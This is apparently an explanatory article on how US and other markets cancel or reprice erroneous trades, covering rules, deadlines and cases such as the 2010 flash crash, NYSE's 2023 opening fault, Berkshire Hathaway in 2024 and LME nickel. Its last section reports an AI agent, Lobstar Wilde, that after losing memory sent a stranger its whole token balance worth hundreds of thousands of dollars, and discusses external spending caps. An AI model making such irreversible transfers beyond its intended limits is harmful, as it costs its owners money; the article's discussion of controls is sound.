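Suppose a share last traded at $40, which serves as the reference price, and regular trading has ended for the day. The guideline is then 10%, or $4. If someone sells at $35.90, the market cancels the trade because the price is 10.25% below the reference. A sale at $36.10 is 9.75% below and stands. A sale at exactly $36 also counts as clearly erroneous, because the rule includes differences equal to the guideline. On 1,000 shares, the seller at $36.10 is $3,900 worse off than at the reference price, while the seller at $35.90 gets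 the shares back.

For a leveraged fund at the same price, the market multiplies the 5% daytime guideline by the fund's leverage. A fund that doubles an index's return gets a 10% guideline, the same as an ordinary share, and one that triples it gets 15%.

### Why the percentages differ

The guidelines roughly follow how far prices can move without any mistake, so low-priced shares get larger percentages, as they do under the price bands. Doubling the guideline in the evening is reasonable because fewer people trade then, and an honest buyer and seller may agree on a price well away from the last sale.

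When many shares move at once, news is a more likely cause than one person's typing error. Cancelling the trades would also affect far more people. According to the rule, an event involving 20 or more securities may include so many trades that they need to become final immediately.

Fixed steps produce sudden changes at the boundaries. The table shows the effect after hours.

| Reference price | Guideline | Allowed distance | Market cancels a sale at or below |
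|---|---|---|---|
| $25.00 | 20% | $5.00 | $20.00 |
| $25.01 | 10% | $2.50 | $22.50 |
| $50.00 | 10% | $5.00 | $45.00 |
| $50.01 | 6% | $3.00 | $47.00 |

A sale at $21 therefore stands if the last trade was at $25.00, but not if it was at $25.01. FINRA avoids such jumps in its rule for unlisted shares, *11893. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in OTC Equity Securities*. Its guideline falls gradually from 20% for a $1 share to 10% for one just under $5, so a $3 share would be at about 15% if the decline is even. The scale is little used, because FINRA rarely cancels trades in unlisted shares and expects the parties to settle disputes privately.

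The number of securities involved can also change the result, and not always in the same direction. These two sales take place after hours.

| Sale | On its own | One of 5 to 19 securities | One of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 share sold at $8.50, 15% below | Stands | Cancelled | Stands |
| $100 share sold at $92, 8% below | Cancelled | Stands | Stands |

For the largest events, FINRA and the exchanges agree on a period to review and on reference prices from before the event began. They then cancel every trade in that period priced at least 30% away from its reference price. Under this threshold, Knight Capital had to keep most of its unwanted trades in 2012.

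### How a market cancels a trade

Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing* requires a request to cancel a trade to come from a member firm or someone associated with one, so an investor depends on the broker to act in time. The firm must give the time of the trade, the security, the number of shares, the price, whether it bought or sold, and the facts that suggest an error. It can contest only a purchase priced too high or a sale priced too low.

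The firm normally has 30 minutes from execution to file a request with Nasdaq. Nasdaq generally rules within 30 minutes of receiving the request, and at the latest by 9:30 the next trading morning.

For trades outside normal hours, Nasdaq may accept a late request, up to 60 minutes after the trade, if the price was more than three times the guideline away from the reference. For the $40 share, that means a sale below $28. A price that breaks the share's 52-week high or low can also qualify.

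A firm that files a request can withdraw it on its own only until Nasdaq notifies the counterparty. After that, both sides must agree to withdraw it. This makes it harder for a firm to file immediately, watch the price, and keep the trade if it turns profitable.

Exchange officials can also start a review themselves, and must generally act within 30 minutes of detecting the trade. In extraordinary circumstances they have until the start of normal trading the next day. Because the exchange's 30 minutes start at detection, it can still act on an error that nobody notices for an hour, when a firm has usually lost its chance to ask for a review.

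FINRA's own officers start almost all reviews, under similar deadlines. The exception is a trade that executes outside the price bands because of a technical fault at a member firm. The firm can ask FINRA to cancel that trade, but must certify that the fault was genuine.

A trade that reaches the guideline may still stand. For trades outside normal hours, and for daytime trades that the bands do not cover, an officer can consider other factors, such as news, volatility, a recent trading halt, a stock split or a system failure. If a company reports a large loss at 4:05 p.m. and its $40 share trades at $35 ten minutes later, the news explains the 12.5% drop, so the officer can let the trade stand or choose a new reference price. These factors do not apply to events involving five or more securities.

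On Nasdaq, a single-stock trade outside normal hours is clearly erroneous only if it reaches the guideline. The additional factors are therefore mainly grounds for letting a trade stand even though it reached the guideline.

The market must tell both sides about a cancellation as soon as practicable, and a side that objects can usually appeal. On the exchange MIAX Pearl, a side that objects has 30 minutes from the ruling to appeal, according to MIAX's *Clearly Erroneous Error Review or Appeal* (2023). Nobody can appeal a ruling that FINRA made jointly with other markets.

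Joint rulings matter because one bad order can execute in several places within a second. If an exchange cancels its share of the trades and FINRA lets the rest stand, two sellers who traded at the same price get different results. FINRA generally follows an exchange that has cancelled trades at about the same price and time. If several exchanges have related trades and one of them lets its trades stand, FINRA will let its own stand too. FINRA's staff decide which trades are close enough to count as related.

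### Why most daytime trades now stand

Until October 2022, officials could cancel a daytime trade even if it was inside the price bands, so firms could not be sure that a trade the market had allowed would stand. Two commenters had raised this problem when the exchanges first proposed the bands, and in 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC recommended that trades inside the bands stand.

FINRA and the exchanges adopted that principle in 2022. NYSE, for example, filed its change to Rule 7.10 on 16 September (SEC, 2022). FINRA argued that the bands can offer better protection than cancellation because they prevent bad trades. It also wanted firms to have more certainty about their trades.

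Despite that certainty, some traders were worse off because the bands are wider than the old guidelines for many shares. The table compares the two for most of the day.

| Share price | Old daytime guideline | Tier 1 band | Tier 2 band |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| $40 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| $100 | 3% | 5% | 10% |

The comparison is approximate because the guidelines are measured from the last sale and the bands from a five-minute average. Suppose a trader mistakenly sells 1,000 shares of a $100 Tier 2 stock at $91. The price is 9% below the reference, three times the old guideline, so the trader could once have expected a cancellation. Now the trade stands and the trader loses $9,000.

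Review in normal hours survives only for listed exceptions.

| Situation | Distance needed for cancellation |
|---|---|
| The plan for price bands does not cover the security or trade, as with warrants and opening auctions | 10%, 5% or 3% |
| Price bands are unavailable | The band percentage |
| A technical fault lets a trade execute outside the bands | The band percentage |
| The reference price is wrong after a corporate action, a new listing or a restart without an auction | The band percentage, from a corrected reference |
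| A system fails to transmit a trading halt properly, and trading continues | None |
| Investors trade on fundamentally wrong information about a security's issuance | None |

An ordinary fat-finger error inside correct bands is not on the list, however obvious it is.

The last exception can cover several days of trading, but it excludes trades that have reached their settlement date. US share trades took three days to settle when FINRA adopted the exception in 2014, and they now take one. If investors trade on wrong information from Monday to Wednesday and FINRA acts on Wednesday evening, the exception will not cover Monday's trades, because their settlement date was Tuesday.

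Outside normal hours, cancellation remains the main remedy, and the exchanges have extended it to their new overnight sessions. Nasdaq relies on its clearly erroneous rules overnight, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). NYSE Arca reviews overnight trades on the same basis as trades in its early and late sessions, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Arca Launches Overnight Trading Hours*.

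At night, a trade can be inside the bands and still be clearly erroneous. A share with reference prices of $60 has a lower overnight band of $48. If someone sells at $50, the trade is within the band, but the price is 16.7% below the reference and the cancellation guideline is 6%. Cancellation also partly fills the gap in the bands for very cheap shares. If a trader mistakenly sells a $2 share for $0.20, the price is far beyond the 20% guideline. For a trade made at 3 a.m., the trader normally has to notice the mistake and file for cancellation by 3:30.

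The exchange 24X now uses the same three percentages to stop orders before they execute. In all its sessions, it rejects limit orders priced more than 10%, 5% or 3% away from the best current prices, depending on the share price. The limits outside its core hours used to be twice as wide, according to PolicyRisk's *Exchange Shields Traders from Wild Price Blunders in All Sessions*.

### The NYSE opening of January 2023

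On 24 January 2023, NYSE started trading in 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities without an opening auction. The auction normally collects buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) traces the fault to maintenance the evening before. Staff had turned on a backup trading system, and when they later tried to shut it down, they sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. An automatic check failed that night, partly because the backup was still running, but staff thought they knew the cause and manually marked the check as passed. Overnight, the backup sent out blank quotes for the 2,824 securities, and the main system then recorded their auctions as complete.

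At 9:30 a.m. NYSE's system cancelled the orders that investors had meant only for the auction and matched the rest. Some of the first trades were at prices far from those elsewhere. One company's shares swung by more than 27% within milliseconds, and 84 securities soon entered trading pauses.

No bands limited the first trades, because the bands depend on the first price. More trades followed before the data processor could calculate the bands and send them back. NYSE's own notice, reproduced in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023), explains how it chose which trades to cancel. A trade had to meet both of these conditions:

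- it took place after 9:30:00 but before NYSE received the bands
- its price was further from the reference price than the band percentage.

About 4,341 trades in 251 securities met both. NYSE acted on its own initiative, using the exception for times when bands are unavailable.

The first condition could lead to different treatment for people who had suffered the same harm. Suppose a Tier 1 share had been trading elsewhere at $50, and its first trade on NYSE was at $40. NYSE would cancel that trade because the price was 20% too low. But the $40 price would also set the first bands, at $38 and $42. If someone else sold at $40 just after the bands arrived, that sale would stand because it was inside them. The exception for wrong reference prices would not help the second seller, because it covers corporate actions, new listings and restarts without an auction, but not a missed opening auction.

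NYSE separately marked about 1,369 trades in the 84 paused securities as aberrant. This removed their prices from the day's official highs and lows but did not cancel the trades. The exchange also paid more than $5.77 million to member firms that filed claims for trading losses.

An exchange needs the power to act without a request because firms may learn of an error too late to file one. NYSE posted a notice at 9:48 that all systems were operational, and its staff did not discover the missing auctions until 10:09. It told members about a problem with the auctions at 10:21. A firm that waited for that announcement had already missed the normal 30-minute deadline for requesting a review of trades made at the opening.

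Other markets reviewed their own trades from the same period. MIAX Pearl let all of its potentially affected trades stand, and said nobody could appeal because it had reached the decision with the other markets and FINRA (Mondo Visione's *MIAX Pearl Equities Clearly Erroneous Execution Review Of Multiple Trades*, 2023).

In March 2026 the SEC fined NYSE $9 million over the incident. By then the exchange had begun checking directly that each auction had taken place and requiring a second person's approval to mark a failed check as passed.

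### Berkshire Hathaway at $185 and at $741,971

In June 2024, the NYSE cancelled trades in Berkshire Hathaway shares at prices that were far too low, but did not cancel others at prices that were far too high.

Berkshire's Class A shares were trading at about $622,000 on the morning of 3 June. Fortune (2024) reported that about a dozen trades went through at $185.10 around 9:50 a.m. In notices reproduced by Markets Media (2024), NYSE blamed a technical problem with the price bands published by the industry's data processor. The faulty bands also halted trading in other stocks.

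NYSE cancelled all Berkshire trades between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30. That cut-off is exactly 3% below $622,390, so the exchange appears to have used the 3% guideline for shares above $50 that price bands do not cover. Berkshire's normal 10% band would have put the cut-off at about $560,000. Either cut-off would have included the trades at $185.

In a letter to the SEC, *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (2024), the brokerage Interactive Brokers gives its account of the high prices that followed the halt. Many small investors saw the $185 price during the halt and placed market orders, hoping to buy at that level. NYSE did not cancel the low trades until nearly 4 p.m., so $185 remained the last published price until trading restarted at 11:35:54. There were then too few sellers to fill the buy orders. The price opened at $648,000, rose to $741,971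 in 98 seconds, then fell by more than $100,000 within seconds.

Interactive Brokers asked the exchanges to cancel the high-priced trades, and it presumes other firms did too. The exchanges refused because the trades were inside the bands.

| Trade | Price | Distance from $622,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the data fault | $185.10 | 99.97% below | Cancelled |
| Restart | $648,000 | 4.2% above | Stood |
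| Peak | $741,971 | 19.3% above | Stood |

A 10% band allowed a trade at a price 19% too high because the band's reference price had risen. With a reference price of $648,000, the upper band would have been $712,800. The reference price must have risen to at least $674,500 for a trade at $741,971 to be inside the bands. It is an average of only the trades since the restart, so a few high prices can raise it quickly.

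Interactive Brokers argued that the old 3% guideline would have covered even the restart price. That is true if the exchange measures from $622,000, the price from before the halt. But the usual reference is the last sale, which was $185 just before the restart and then rose with each trade, so an official would have had to choose the earlier price instead. Rule 11892 still allows this substitution for widespread system problems, but only for trades that are open to review. The old rule would therefore have allowed NYSE to cancel the trades but not required it to.

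The case for cancelling is also weaker than the prices alone suggest. The buyers deliberately placed market orders, which carry no price guarantee, and even Interactive Brokers called the orders unwise. Someone who sold at $700,000 had done nothing wrong. But the buyers were reacting to a false price that the exchange had left in public view.

Interactive Brokers had a strong interest in the argument because it had lost about $48 million (Bloomberg, 2024). It asked the SEC to let exchanges cancel trades inside the bands in extraordinary cases, perhaps only when most exchanges agree. It also proposed narrower bands of 5% or $25,000, whichever is less, for shares priced above $10,000, and a reference price that gives weight to the last orderly price before a halt.

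### Rules for options and futures

Options exchanges often correct the price instead of cancelling the trade. Under a rule that NYSE Arca proposed for its options market in 2013, the exchange would automatically adjust the price of a trade made in obvious error if neither side was a customer, according to the SEC. The two sides could instead agree on a different price or agree to cancel the trade.

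Price adjustment suits professional options traders because they often hedge at once. Suppose a trader buys an option worth $5 for $1 because the seller made a mistake, then sells shares to offset the risk. If the exchange cancels the option trade, the trader is left with only the share sale and could lose money if the shares rise. If the exchange changes the price to, say, $4.70, the trader loses most of the discount but stays hedged.

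Because an option may go a whole day without trading, the options exchanges use a theoretical price as the reference. In a later SEC filing, one exchange brought its rule into line with the others and added more objective standards, but acknowledged that staff still have to make subjective judgments when calculating the theoretical price.

The parties to a trade can also resolve an error themselves. In September 2026 the exchange group Cboe was due to introduce an online tool that lets firms adjust or cancel options trades by mutual agreement (Nikolova, 2026, *Cboe to launch self-service Mutual Adjust/Bust tool in Customer Web Portal*).

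CME, the US futures exchange, sets a "non-reviewable range" around its estimate of a contract's fair value. It lets trades inside the range stand and can adjust or cancel those outside it. If the fair value is 5,000 points and the range is 10 points either side, a purchase at 5,008 stands. If someone buys at 5,030, CME could change the price to 5,010, the edge of the range. The buyer then loses 10 points, about as much as a buyer whose trade was just inside the range. Repricing avoids the all-or-nothing result in the stock market, where a few cents can decide whether a seller bears the whole loss or none of it.

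EU law requires exchanges to be able to cancel, vary or correct trades in exceptional cases, but lets each exchange set its own thresholds. Eurex, a derivatives exchange based in Germany, sets a "mistrade range" for each product and considers a request only if the trade's price was outside that range.

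## Discretion, finality and who bears the loss

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, many US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. The exchanges decided which trades to cancel only after the market had closed. Their officials agreed to void trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40, according to SEC chairman Schapiro's *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010) to Congress.

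The decision voided 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. The shares in those trades were worth $212.4 million at 2:40 prices. More than a third of the trades took place at five cents or less, mostly because of "stub quotes". Market makers had to display a buying and a selling price all day, and some met this duty with a one-cent bid that they never expected anyone to accept. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from nearly $40 to one cent and recovered within seconds.

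The regulators found no evidence that a fat-finger error had caused the crash. There were no genuine buyers left for investors' market and stop orders. The exchanges therefore used a rule written for obvious errors to undo many trades whose sellers had apparently entered the orders they intended.

### Where the 60% line fell

The staff report calls 60% "relatively high", because exchanges typically used 10% to 20% for errors involving one or a few securities. The choice mattered most for exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which made up 227 of the 326 securities. The table shows ETF trades between 2:40 and 3:00, grouped by how far the price was below its 2:40 level.

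| Distance below the 2:40 price | ETF trades | Result under the 60% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 17,321 | Stood |
| 30% to 50% | 3,192 | Stood |
| 50% to 60% | 1,148 | Stood |
| 60% to 70% | 758 | Cancelled |
| 70% to 100% | 10,322 | Cancelled |

Sellers in the 50% to 60% group received $7.7 million for shares that had been worth at least twice as much a few minutes earlier. They therefore lost at least $7.7 million and recovered none of it, while sellers who had done slightly worse recovered all of their losses.

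Shares in Procter & Gamble fell to $39.37, about 36% below their 2:40 price, so trades at that price also stood. Under the 30% threshold that now applies to events of this size, the exchanges would have voided Procter & Gamble trades at about $43 or less, along with another 4,340 of the ETF trades.

### A purchase voided after a resale

Cancelling a trade can also create a loss for someone who has already acted on it. Suppose a share was at $40 at 2:40. During the crash, a trader buys 1,000 shares at $15.60 (61% below that price) and resells them two minutes later at $24 (40% below). The share then returns to $40. If the purchase is cancelled but the resale stands, the trader has to buy 1,000 shares at $40 to deliver the ones sold at $24, and loses $16,000.

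That evening the exchange voids the purchase but not the resale. The trader gets back the $15,600 he paid, but still has to deliver 1,000 shares to the person who bought them at $24. He buys them in the market for $40,000 and loses $16,000. The table compares each person's result with the value of the shares at $40. The last column shows the results if the exchange instead keeps the first trade but moves its price to $16, the edge of the permitted range.

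| Person | Both trades stand | First trade voided | First trade repriced to $16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original seller | Loses $24,400 | Breaks even | Loses $24,000 |
| Trader | Gains $8,400 | Loses $16,000 | Gains $8,000 |
| Buyer at $24 | Gains $16,000 | Gains $16,000 | Gains $16,000 |

Voiding the purchase protects the original seller, but the trader bears the whole cost. The person who gained most keeps the whole profit because their trade was only 40% below the reference price. If the trader had paid $16.40 instead of $15.60, his purchase would have stood at 59% below the reference price, and he would have made $7,600.

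The trader also bears a risk between the crash and the ruling. If the share rises to $45 before he learns that he has no shares to deliver, his loss grows to $21,000. Traders faced a similar problem after the NYSE's missed opening auctions in January 2023. Gary DeWaal, a lawyer quoted in Katten's *Bloomberg Speaks With Gary DeWaal on NYSE Glitch Implications* (2023), said that traders often open or close other positions automatically after a trade, so if an exchange cancels the original trade, they are left with positions that no longer make sense.

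### Why the SEC cut discretion

The rules in force in May 2010 set a minimum gap from the reference price for cancelling trades, but officials could choose a larger one. For an event involving five or more securities, the minimum was 10%. A trader who bought at 25% or 50% below the 2:40 price could not tell whether the purchase would be cancelled, because officials had not yet met to set the threshold.

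The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) cites reports that the lack of clear guidelines had added to investors' confusion. The exchange BATS told the SEC that the cancelled trades were announced late because the exchanges and FINRA had needed time to agree on a percentage.

In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that required officials to apply fixed percentages, rather than use their discretion, for larger events and for trades around a pause in a single stock.

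BlackRock, an asset manager, and CSS, a trading firm, objected that the rules still left officials too much discretion, because they could sometimes choose the reference price and so the outcome. BATS replied that the last sale was sometimes the wrong reference. The Berkshire Hathaway case of 2024 supports BATS's view, since the last sale before trading restarted was at $185 for a share worth about $622,000.

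Knight Capital wanted the rules to rely more on judgment and less on numerical thresholds, particularly for thinly traded shares and after important news. When its router failed two years later, it had to keep most of its unwanted trades because of the 30% threshold.

Knight was also one of four firms that asked the markets to adjust prices instead of cancelling trades. They worried about traders who believed they had hedged a position and then found that one side of it had been cancelled. GETCO, a large electronic trading firm, argued that uncertainty about cancellations is worst in a volatile market, because some firms stop trading until they know what they own. Adjustment removes the uncertainty about the position, but not necessarily the loss. If the exchange had repriced the purchase in the example to $40, the trader would still have lost $16,000.

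### The case for cancelling

Cancelling a trade at an absurd price takes away a gain that the other side had little reason to expect. The SEC gave this as the traditional justification for the thresholds, under which exchanges cancel a trade only if its price is so far from the market that the parties should have been "on notice" that it might be an error. A market maker who buys a $40 share for one cent can hardly claim to have relied on the price. The argument is weaker for someone who pays $28 for it during a crash, since that may be an honest estimate of its value at that moment.

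Cancellation also protects people who made a slip or misunderstood the risks of an order. The CFTC and SEC thought small investors might have been on the losing side of some of the worst trades on 6 May, because many use stop orders to limit their losses. A stop order set at $36 can execute at one cent if no better bid is left.

Other traders benefit too if the market corrects a false price quickly. According to Bloomberg Law, regulators and exchanges used to see erroneous trades as a matter for the two parties, but after 2010 they came to treat them as a threat to an orderly market. A Chinese case supports the newer view. *Fat‐Finger Trade and Market Quality* (2016) found that an erroneous computer order on 16 August 2013 made China's markets for shares and share futures excessively volatile and hard to trade in. For a short time index returns were also predictable, a sign that prices were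 not reflecting available information.

The study measured the damage from an error but did not measure the effect of cancelling the trades. A cancellation corrects the record but cannot help an investor who saw a false price at 2:47 and sold because of it. The benefit to other traders therefore depends on how quickly the trades are cancelled. On 6 May the exchanges did not agree on a standard until the market had closed, long after prices had recovered.

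### Fear of supplying liquidity

A crash ends when someone is willing to buy, but the threat of cancellation makes buying less attractive. The trader in the example improved the price for the original seller, who might otherwise have sold at one cent. If he expects to keep $8,400 when the trade stands and lose $16,000 when the exchange cancels it, buying is worthwhile only if the chance of cancellation is below about 34%.

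When prices fell in the flash crash, some automated systems shut down, and traders had to decide whether to restart them. The regulators' final report found that one factor they considered was "the potential for trades to be broken", according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The report also concluded that uncertainty about when exchanges will void trades can affect firms' willingness to supply liquidity, as quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report Lessons Learned From the Flash Crash*.

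The risk of cancelled trades was probably not the main reason firms withdrew from the market during the flash crash of May 6, 2010. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC adviser, describes how SEC teams interviewed market makers, high-frequency traders and other firms that summer. The firms said that prices were moving too fast, that they were reaching their limits on positions and losses, and that they could not tell whether their price data were correct. Berman does not mention cancelled trades among their reasons.

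He was puzzled that nobody had stepped in to buy Procter & Gamble when it was down 23%. Buying all the shares traded in that minute would have taken $25 million, and the price rose by more than 25% within the next five minutes. This may be partly because buyers feared their trades would be cancelled. The fall was well beyond the 10% minimum for cancellation, so a buyer could not be sure of keeping the shares.

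### Moral hazard

Firms have less reason to prevent mistakes if they expect an exchange to rescue them. This is an example of moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will bear part of the cost.

Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of making a trading error that costs $2 million, an expected loss of $20,000 a year. A better pre-trade check would prevent the error and costs $15,000 a year, so the firm buys it. If the firm expects the exchange to cancel half of such trades, its expected loss falls to $10,000 and the check costs more than it saves. The firm then goes without the check, and each cancellation moves some of the cost of its errors to counterparties who had no say in that decision.

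IOSCO accepts that an exchange may let an erroneous trade stand if the only reason to cancel it is that someone made a mistake. The legitimate purpose of such a policy is to make users take appropriate care.

The record of large errors suggests that fear of loss is not enough to make firms careful. Knight lost more than $460 million and Citigroup lost $48 million in markets that offered them little or no relief, and both had left out simple checks that would have prevented most of the damage. Firms may still be more careless when the rules make it easy to cancel or reprice erroneous trades, but strict rules do not guarantee good controls. Regulators can also punish carelessness even when many of the bad trades are undone. Exchanges cancelled or repriced many of Goldman Sachs's erroneous options trades in 2013, and the SEC later fined the firm $7 million for its weak controls.

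### Nickel on the London Metal Exchange

The London Metal Exchange (LME) used its discretion in March 2022 to cancel eight hours of trading in nickel. Russia, a major producer, had invaded Ukraine, and fears about supply, not a mistyped order, had raised the price from about $27,000 a tonne to more than $101,000 in three trading days.

*Central Clearing and Trade Cancellation* (Heilbron, 2024), a study for a research office of the US Treasury, explains why the exchange intervened. The exchange's clearing house, LME Clear, guarantees trades and collects collateral, called margin, from its members. Anyone who has sold nickel for future delivery must hand over more margin when the price rises. Tsingshan, a large Chinese stainless steel producer, had sold between 100,000 and 300,000 tonnes this way, but only about a fifth of this was on the LME, and the exchange could not fully see the rest.

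In court filings, the LME set out what it thought would have happened if it had kept collecting margin on the morning of 8 March:

- A margin call of $19.75 billion would have pushed seven of the clearing house's 45 members into default.
- These defaults would have cost about $2.6 billion, $220 million more than the collateral and funds set aside to cover them.
- To cover the gap and refill its default fund, the clearing house would have needed another $1.17 billion from members, which threatened five more with default.
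- That second round would have added $170 million in losses.

The LME instead suspended trading and voided all trades made since the market opened that day. This relieved firms that had bet on lower prices and took away the profits of those that had sold at the top. Elliott Associates, a hedge fund manager, had sold 9,660 tonnes during those hours. Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued for about $472 million. The High Court rejected their claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. According to Heilbron, the litigation confirmed that an exchange has wide latitude to decide when a market is disorderly and to cancel trades on that basis.

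Heilbron used public data on margin breaches to test how serious the danger was. A breach occurs when a price change leaves a member owing more than the collateral it has posted. The clearing house's largest breach in the first quarter of 2022 was $2.0 billion, or 182% of its default fund. At a comparison group of large clearing houses, no breach before March 2022 had exceeded 50% of the default fund. These figures support the LME's claim that its clearing house was in real danger, but they do not show that members would have defaulted. A member in breach may still pay, and the more detailed estimates came from the LME, which was defending itself in court.

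Heilbron extends the moral hazard argument to the clearing house. When a member defaults and its own collateral and fund contribution run out, LME Clear has to use some of its own capital before it draws on the other members' contributions. This gives it a reason to watch how much risk its members take. If the exchange can cancel the trades instead, the clearing house keeps its capital and has less reason to watch. Heilbron argues this from incentives and does not measure whether LME Clear or its members became less careful afterwards.

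The LME's overnight staff had contributed to the crisis by switching off the nickel price bands, which let the price rise faster. In March 2025 the FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million (about $12 million) for inadequate systems and controls. The fine was 2.5% of what the two firms had claimed. The LME had acted lawfully in cancelling the trades, but most of the cost of its weak controls fell on traders who had done nothing wrong.

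### Quoine and Kraken

A platform needs an existing legal right to cancel trades, however obvious the error. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency platform in Singapore, led to trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed them the next day, although its terms said that filled orders were irreversible. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the reversal had breached Quoine's contract with B2C2, the trading firm that had gained from the trades.

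Kraken, another cryptocurrency exchange, let its trades stand after an extreme price fall in November 2026. Heavy selling began in its Canadian-dollar markets on the evening of 20 November, and bitcoin reached a low of C$24,250 the next morning. That was about US$16,900, 71% below the price in US dollars, according to *Bitcoin Crashes to $17K on Kraken as Exchange Refuses to Reverse Trades* (Cole, 2026). Kraken said its platform had processed every order correctly and it had found no sign of a breach.

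CoinLab's *Kraken* (2026) reports that customers traded about 22.4 bitcoin in the 15 minutes that included the low. Even if all of those trades had been at C$24,250, the sellers would have lost less than US$1 million compared with the price elsewhere. Total losses were probably larger, because the price was also far too low in the preceding hours.

A percentage rule might not have settled the case, because the answer would have depended on whether the rule measured from Kraken's own recent prices or from prices elsewhere. The low was 71% below the wider market, which is beyond even the 60% cut-off of 2010, but it was only 28% below the price of about C$33,750 at which bitcoin had already traded on Kraken in the previous hour. The price also fell slowly, which makes a single slip unlikely and gave buyers hours to respond.

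Some cryptocurrency exchanges do not promise that trades are final. Gemini, for example, tells its customers that it may need to nullify trades to maintain a fair and orderly market. This gives it the contractual basis for nullifying trades that Quoine lacked, but customers still cannot tell from that wording which trades will be nullified.

The table compares the four decisions.

| Case | Basis for the decision | Result | Who bore the loss |
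|---|---|---|---|
| US exchanges, 2010 | A rule with a minimum distance, and a cut-off chosen afterwards | Trades at least 60% away cancelled | Sellers just inside the cut-off, and buyers who had already resold |
| LME, 2022 | A broad power in the exchange's rules | All of that morning's nickel trades cancelled | Firms that had sold at high prices |
| Quoine, 2017 | No contractual right | Reversal held to be a breach of contract | Quoine, which was liable to B2C2 |
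| Kraken, 2026 | Completed trades are final | All trades stood | Customers who had sold at low prices |

### What a published number buys

If the exchanges had published the 60% cut-off before 6 May, the trader in the earlier example could have bid $16.10 instead of $15.60. His purchase would have been certain to stand, and he would have made $7,900 by reselling at $24. The seller would have received 50 cents more per share, and far more than a stub quote would have paid. A known limit encourages people to bid just inside it, where bids are most needed in a falling market.

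Most futures exchanges have long set "no-bust" ranges, similar to CME's non-reviewable range. According to *FIA issues best-practice error trade recommendations*, FIA recommended them so that exchanges would cancel only errors that significantly affect the market.

CME also uses its range to prevent bad trades. After the chain of stop orders in July 2003, it introduced a control that pauses trading when such a chain would push the price outside the range. On 6 May 2010, the range for its main share index future was six points in either direction. The control stopped trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and the price then began to recover.

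A published threshold also saves time, because officials do not have to negotiate a percentage while traders wait to learn what they own. Large firms also find it harder to lobby for a cut-off that includes their own losing trades.

Under a fixed price threshold for cancelling trades, people whose mistaken trades fall just inside the threshold get no relief and bear the loss. Officials with discretion could treat them like people just outside it, but they would then have to draw another line elsewhere or leave everyone uncertain about which trades will stand.

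Traders can also exploit a known cancellation threshold by trying to profit from others' mistakes at prices just inside it. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, warned the SEC of a more elaborate scheme. If an event involves 19 securities, the threshold is 10%. A trader who wants to keep purchases made at 20% below the reference price could cause an erroneous trade in a 20th security, which would raise the threshold to 30% for all of them. The SEC replied that it would prosecute manipulation.

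Repricing trades to the edge of the permitted range, as CME can do, removes the sudden change in losses at the threshold. With a 30% threshold and a reference price of $40, anyone who sold 1,000 shares at $28 or less would receive $28,000 and lose $12,000, whether the original price was $27.99 or one cent. This loss works like an insurance deductible, giving a firm that makes a mistake a reason to avoid the next one. The trader who bought at $15.60 and resold at $24 would break even instead of losing $16,000, because the exchange would move both trades to $28. However, a trader who made even the most obvious mistake would have to accept a 30% loss.

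## Checking an AI agent's action before it is taken

On 22 February 2026, the AI agent Lobstar Wilde meant to send a stranger a small tip but gave away about 52.4 million units of a cryptocurrency. The right number seems to have been about 52,439. The stranger had asked for 4 SOL, another cryptocurrency (about $320 in total), to treat an uncle's tetanus.

The agent's developer, Nik Pash, blames lost memory in a post-mortem, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he published under the name pashpashpash. Lobstar Wilde had regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, a token that strangers had named after it, and gave the tokens to people who begged for money. Its session then crashed because a tool's name exceeded the AI provider's 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations.

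The agent recovered the habit but not the knowledge of what its wallet held. The wallet already contained about 5% of all LOBSTAR tokens, a gift from the token's creator, and none of the agent's files mentioned them. The agent bought about $300 of tokens for the stranger, then checked the balance, mistook all of it for the new purchase and sent it.

According to ForkLog, an X user suggested instead that the agent made a decimal error, misreading raw data from another program and sending 1,000 times too many tokens.

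Estimates of the loss also differ. The agent put it at $250,000 in its post, while Pash says it was roughly $450,000. ForkLog gives $440,000, based on a price the token reached after the transfer. The stranger got only about $40,000, because selling so many tokens drove the price down.

Both explanations may be right. At the prices these estimates imply, 52,439 tokens were worth between $250 and $450. If the agent read its balance as 1,000 times smaller than it was, the balance would have looked like the $300 purchase it had just made. A decimal error in the amount alone is less likely, because the wrong amount would have to match the wallet's balance by chance.

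A cap of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped the gift at any of these valuations and let the usual gifts through. The wallet's software would have to calculate the transfer's value, because an agent that misreads its balance will also underestimate the transfer. The cap would also have to be stored outside the conversation so that a new session could not erase it.

Pash limited the agent's starting funds to $50,000, but this was not enough because strangers then added tokens worth far more. *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026) reports that some developers let agents make small transfers alone but require several signatures or a delay for larger ones.

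### A procedure for a purchasing agent

Similar limits can control an agent that buys supplies. Suppose an office's agent usually orders 10 boxes of printer paper at a catalogue price of $40 each. A program between the agent and the shop could check each order as follows:

```text
receive order: item, quantity, price
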